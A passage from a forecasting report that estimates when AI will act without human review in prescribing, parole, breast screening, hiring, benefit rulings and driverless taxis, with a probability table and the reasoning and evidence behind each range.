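The low end of each range below gives the quick case a weight of 20%, and the high end gives it 50%. The 20% weight matches the panel's rough chance of general AI by 2039, and the 50% weight allows for the panel's forecast having been too slow. For prescriptions by 2035, the low end is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 55%, or 15%, and the high end is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 55%, or 30%. Figures above 10% are rounded to the nearest five percentage points.

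| Milestone | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 | Observation that would move the estimate most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 2–3% | 15–30% | 40–60% | Congress recognises AI as a prescriber |
| Parole | 5–7% | 10–20% | 25–40% | A state makes release automatic for low scores unless an official objects |
| Breast screening | 7–10% | 35–50% | 65–75% | A trial counts later cancers among women whose scans only AI read |
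| Hiring | 9–15% | 30–45% | 55–70% | A ruling in *Mobley v. Workday* on who made the decisions |
| Benefits | 2–4% | 10–20% | 25–45% | One state drops the signature and the courts allow it |
| Taxis | 25–35% | 65–75% | 90–95% | Trips stop doubling each year |

The ranges reflect only uncertainty about the weights. The inputs could also be wrong, so a result somewhat outside a range shouldn't surprise anyone.

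Utah has moved furthest towards the prescription milestone. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot's waiver lasts twelve months from launch. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state's three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review.

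Earlier plans in Utah have slipped, however. In July, Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated renewals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*), but in November a licensed practitioner still authorised every request (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). If a simple renewal takes this long, a first prescription without human review before 2028 would be quick.

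Suppose Utah allows one in 2028. On the logistic curve, going from one state to ten takes 25 years at the parole speed, which puts the tenth state in 2053, and about six at the mortgage speed, which puts it around 2034. Tanner cites a count by the advisory firm Manatt Health of more than 280 state bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026. By the end of July, 33 had become law in 22 states. But that total includes restrictions as well as permissions, and California and Illinois have passed laws that keep some decisions with professionals.

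Federal law also limits prescribing to licensed professionals, and states can't waive that limit. A bill introduced in the House in January 2025 would let AI prescribe if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). If the bill passed, it would become more likely than not that ten states would allow AI to prescribe by 2035.

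For parole, the slow case uses Laplace's rule for events that haven't happened yet. After 98 years without an example, the chance of at least one in the next *n* years is *n*/(99 + *n*). That gives 4% by 2030, 8% by 2035 and 16% by 2045. The quick case is much higher because it drops the rule's assumption that conditions stay the same. Louisiana made a score binding in a single legislative session, although it did so to keep people in prison. A state with overcrowded prisons might make a score binding to let people out, but a single murder by someone released this way could end the policy.

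Sweden's breast screening trial already cut radiologists' reading work by nearly as much as is possible while one person reads every image. A programme still short of radiologists after a similar cut has a strong reason to let AI clear the easiest scans alone. Britain's main trial results are still years away, so a Swedish or Spanish region is more likely to do this first.

Employers face fewer formal obstacles, and AI can already conduct the interview. But they would not gain much by removing the recruiter's final review, because the few minutes it takes cost far less than the offer itself. The change is most likely to start in high-volume jobs with quick turnover. If Workday wins *Mobley v. Workday* because recruiters formally made the decisions, the estimate for 2035 should fall by perhaps ten points.

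Under Nevada's plan to have AI draft unemployment rulings, dropping the referee's signature would save only the last five minutes of work on each ruling. It would also invite a lawsuit, because federal law entitles claimants to a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal. Removing the signature is the milestone most likely to mislead, because referees could give up nearly all their real authority by 2035 while every state still requires them to sign.

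The taxi estimate for 2030 is lower than the roughly even chance implied by the panel's median forecast. Six years of doubling leaves no room for a long suspension like the one that ended Cruise's business, and one software fault can affect a whole fleet. But a delay of two or three years would barely change the figure for 2035, because the companies already have permission to operate without a driver and mainly need more cars and cities.
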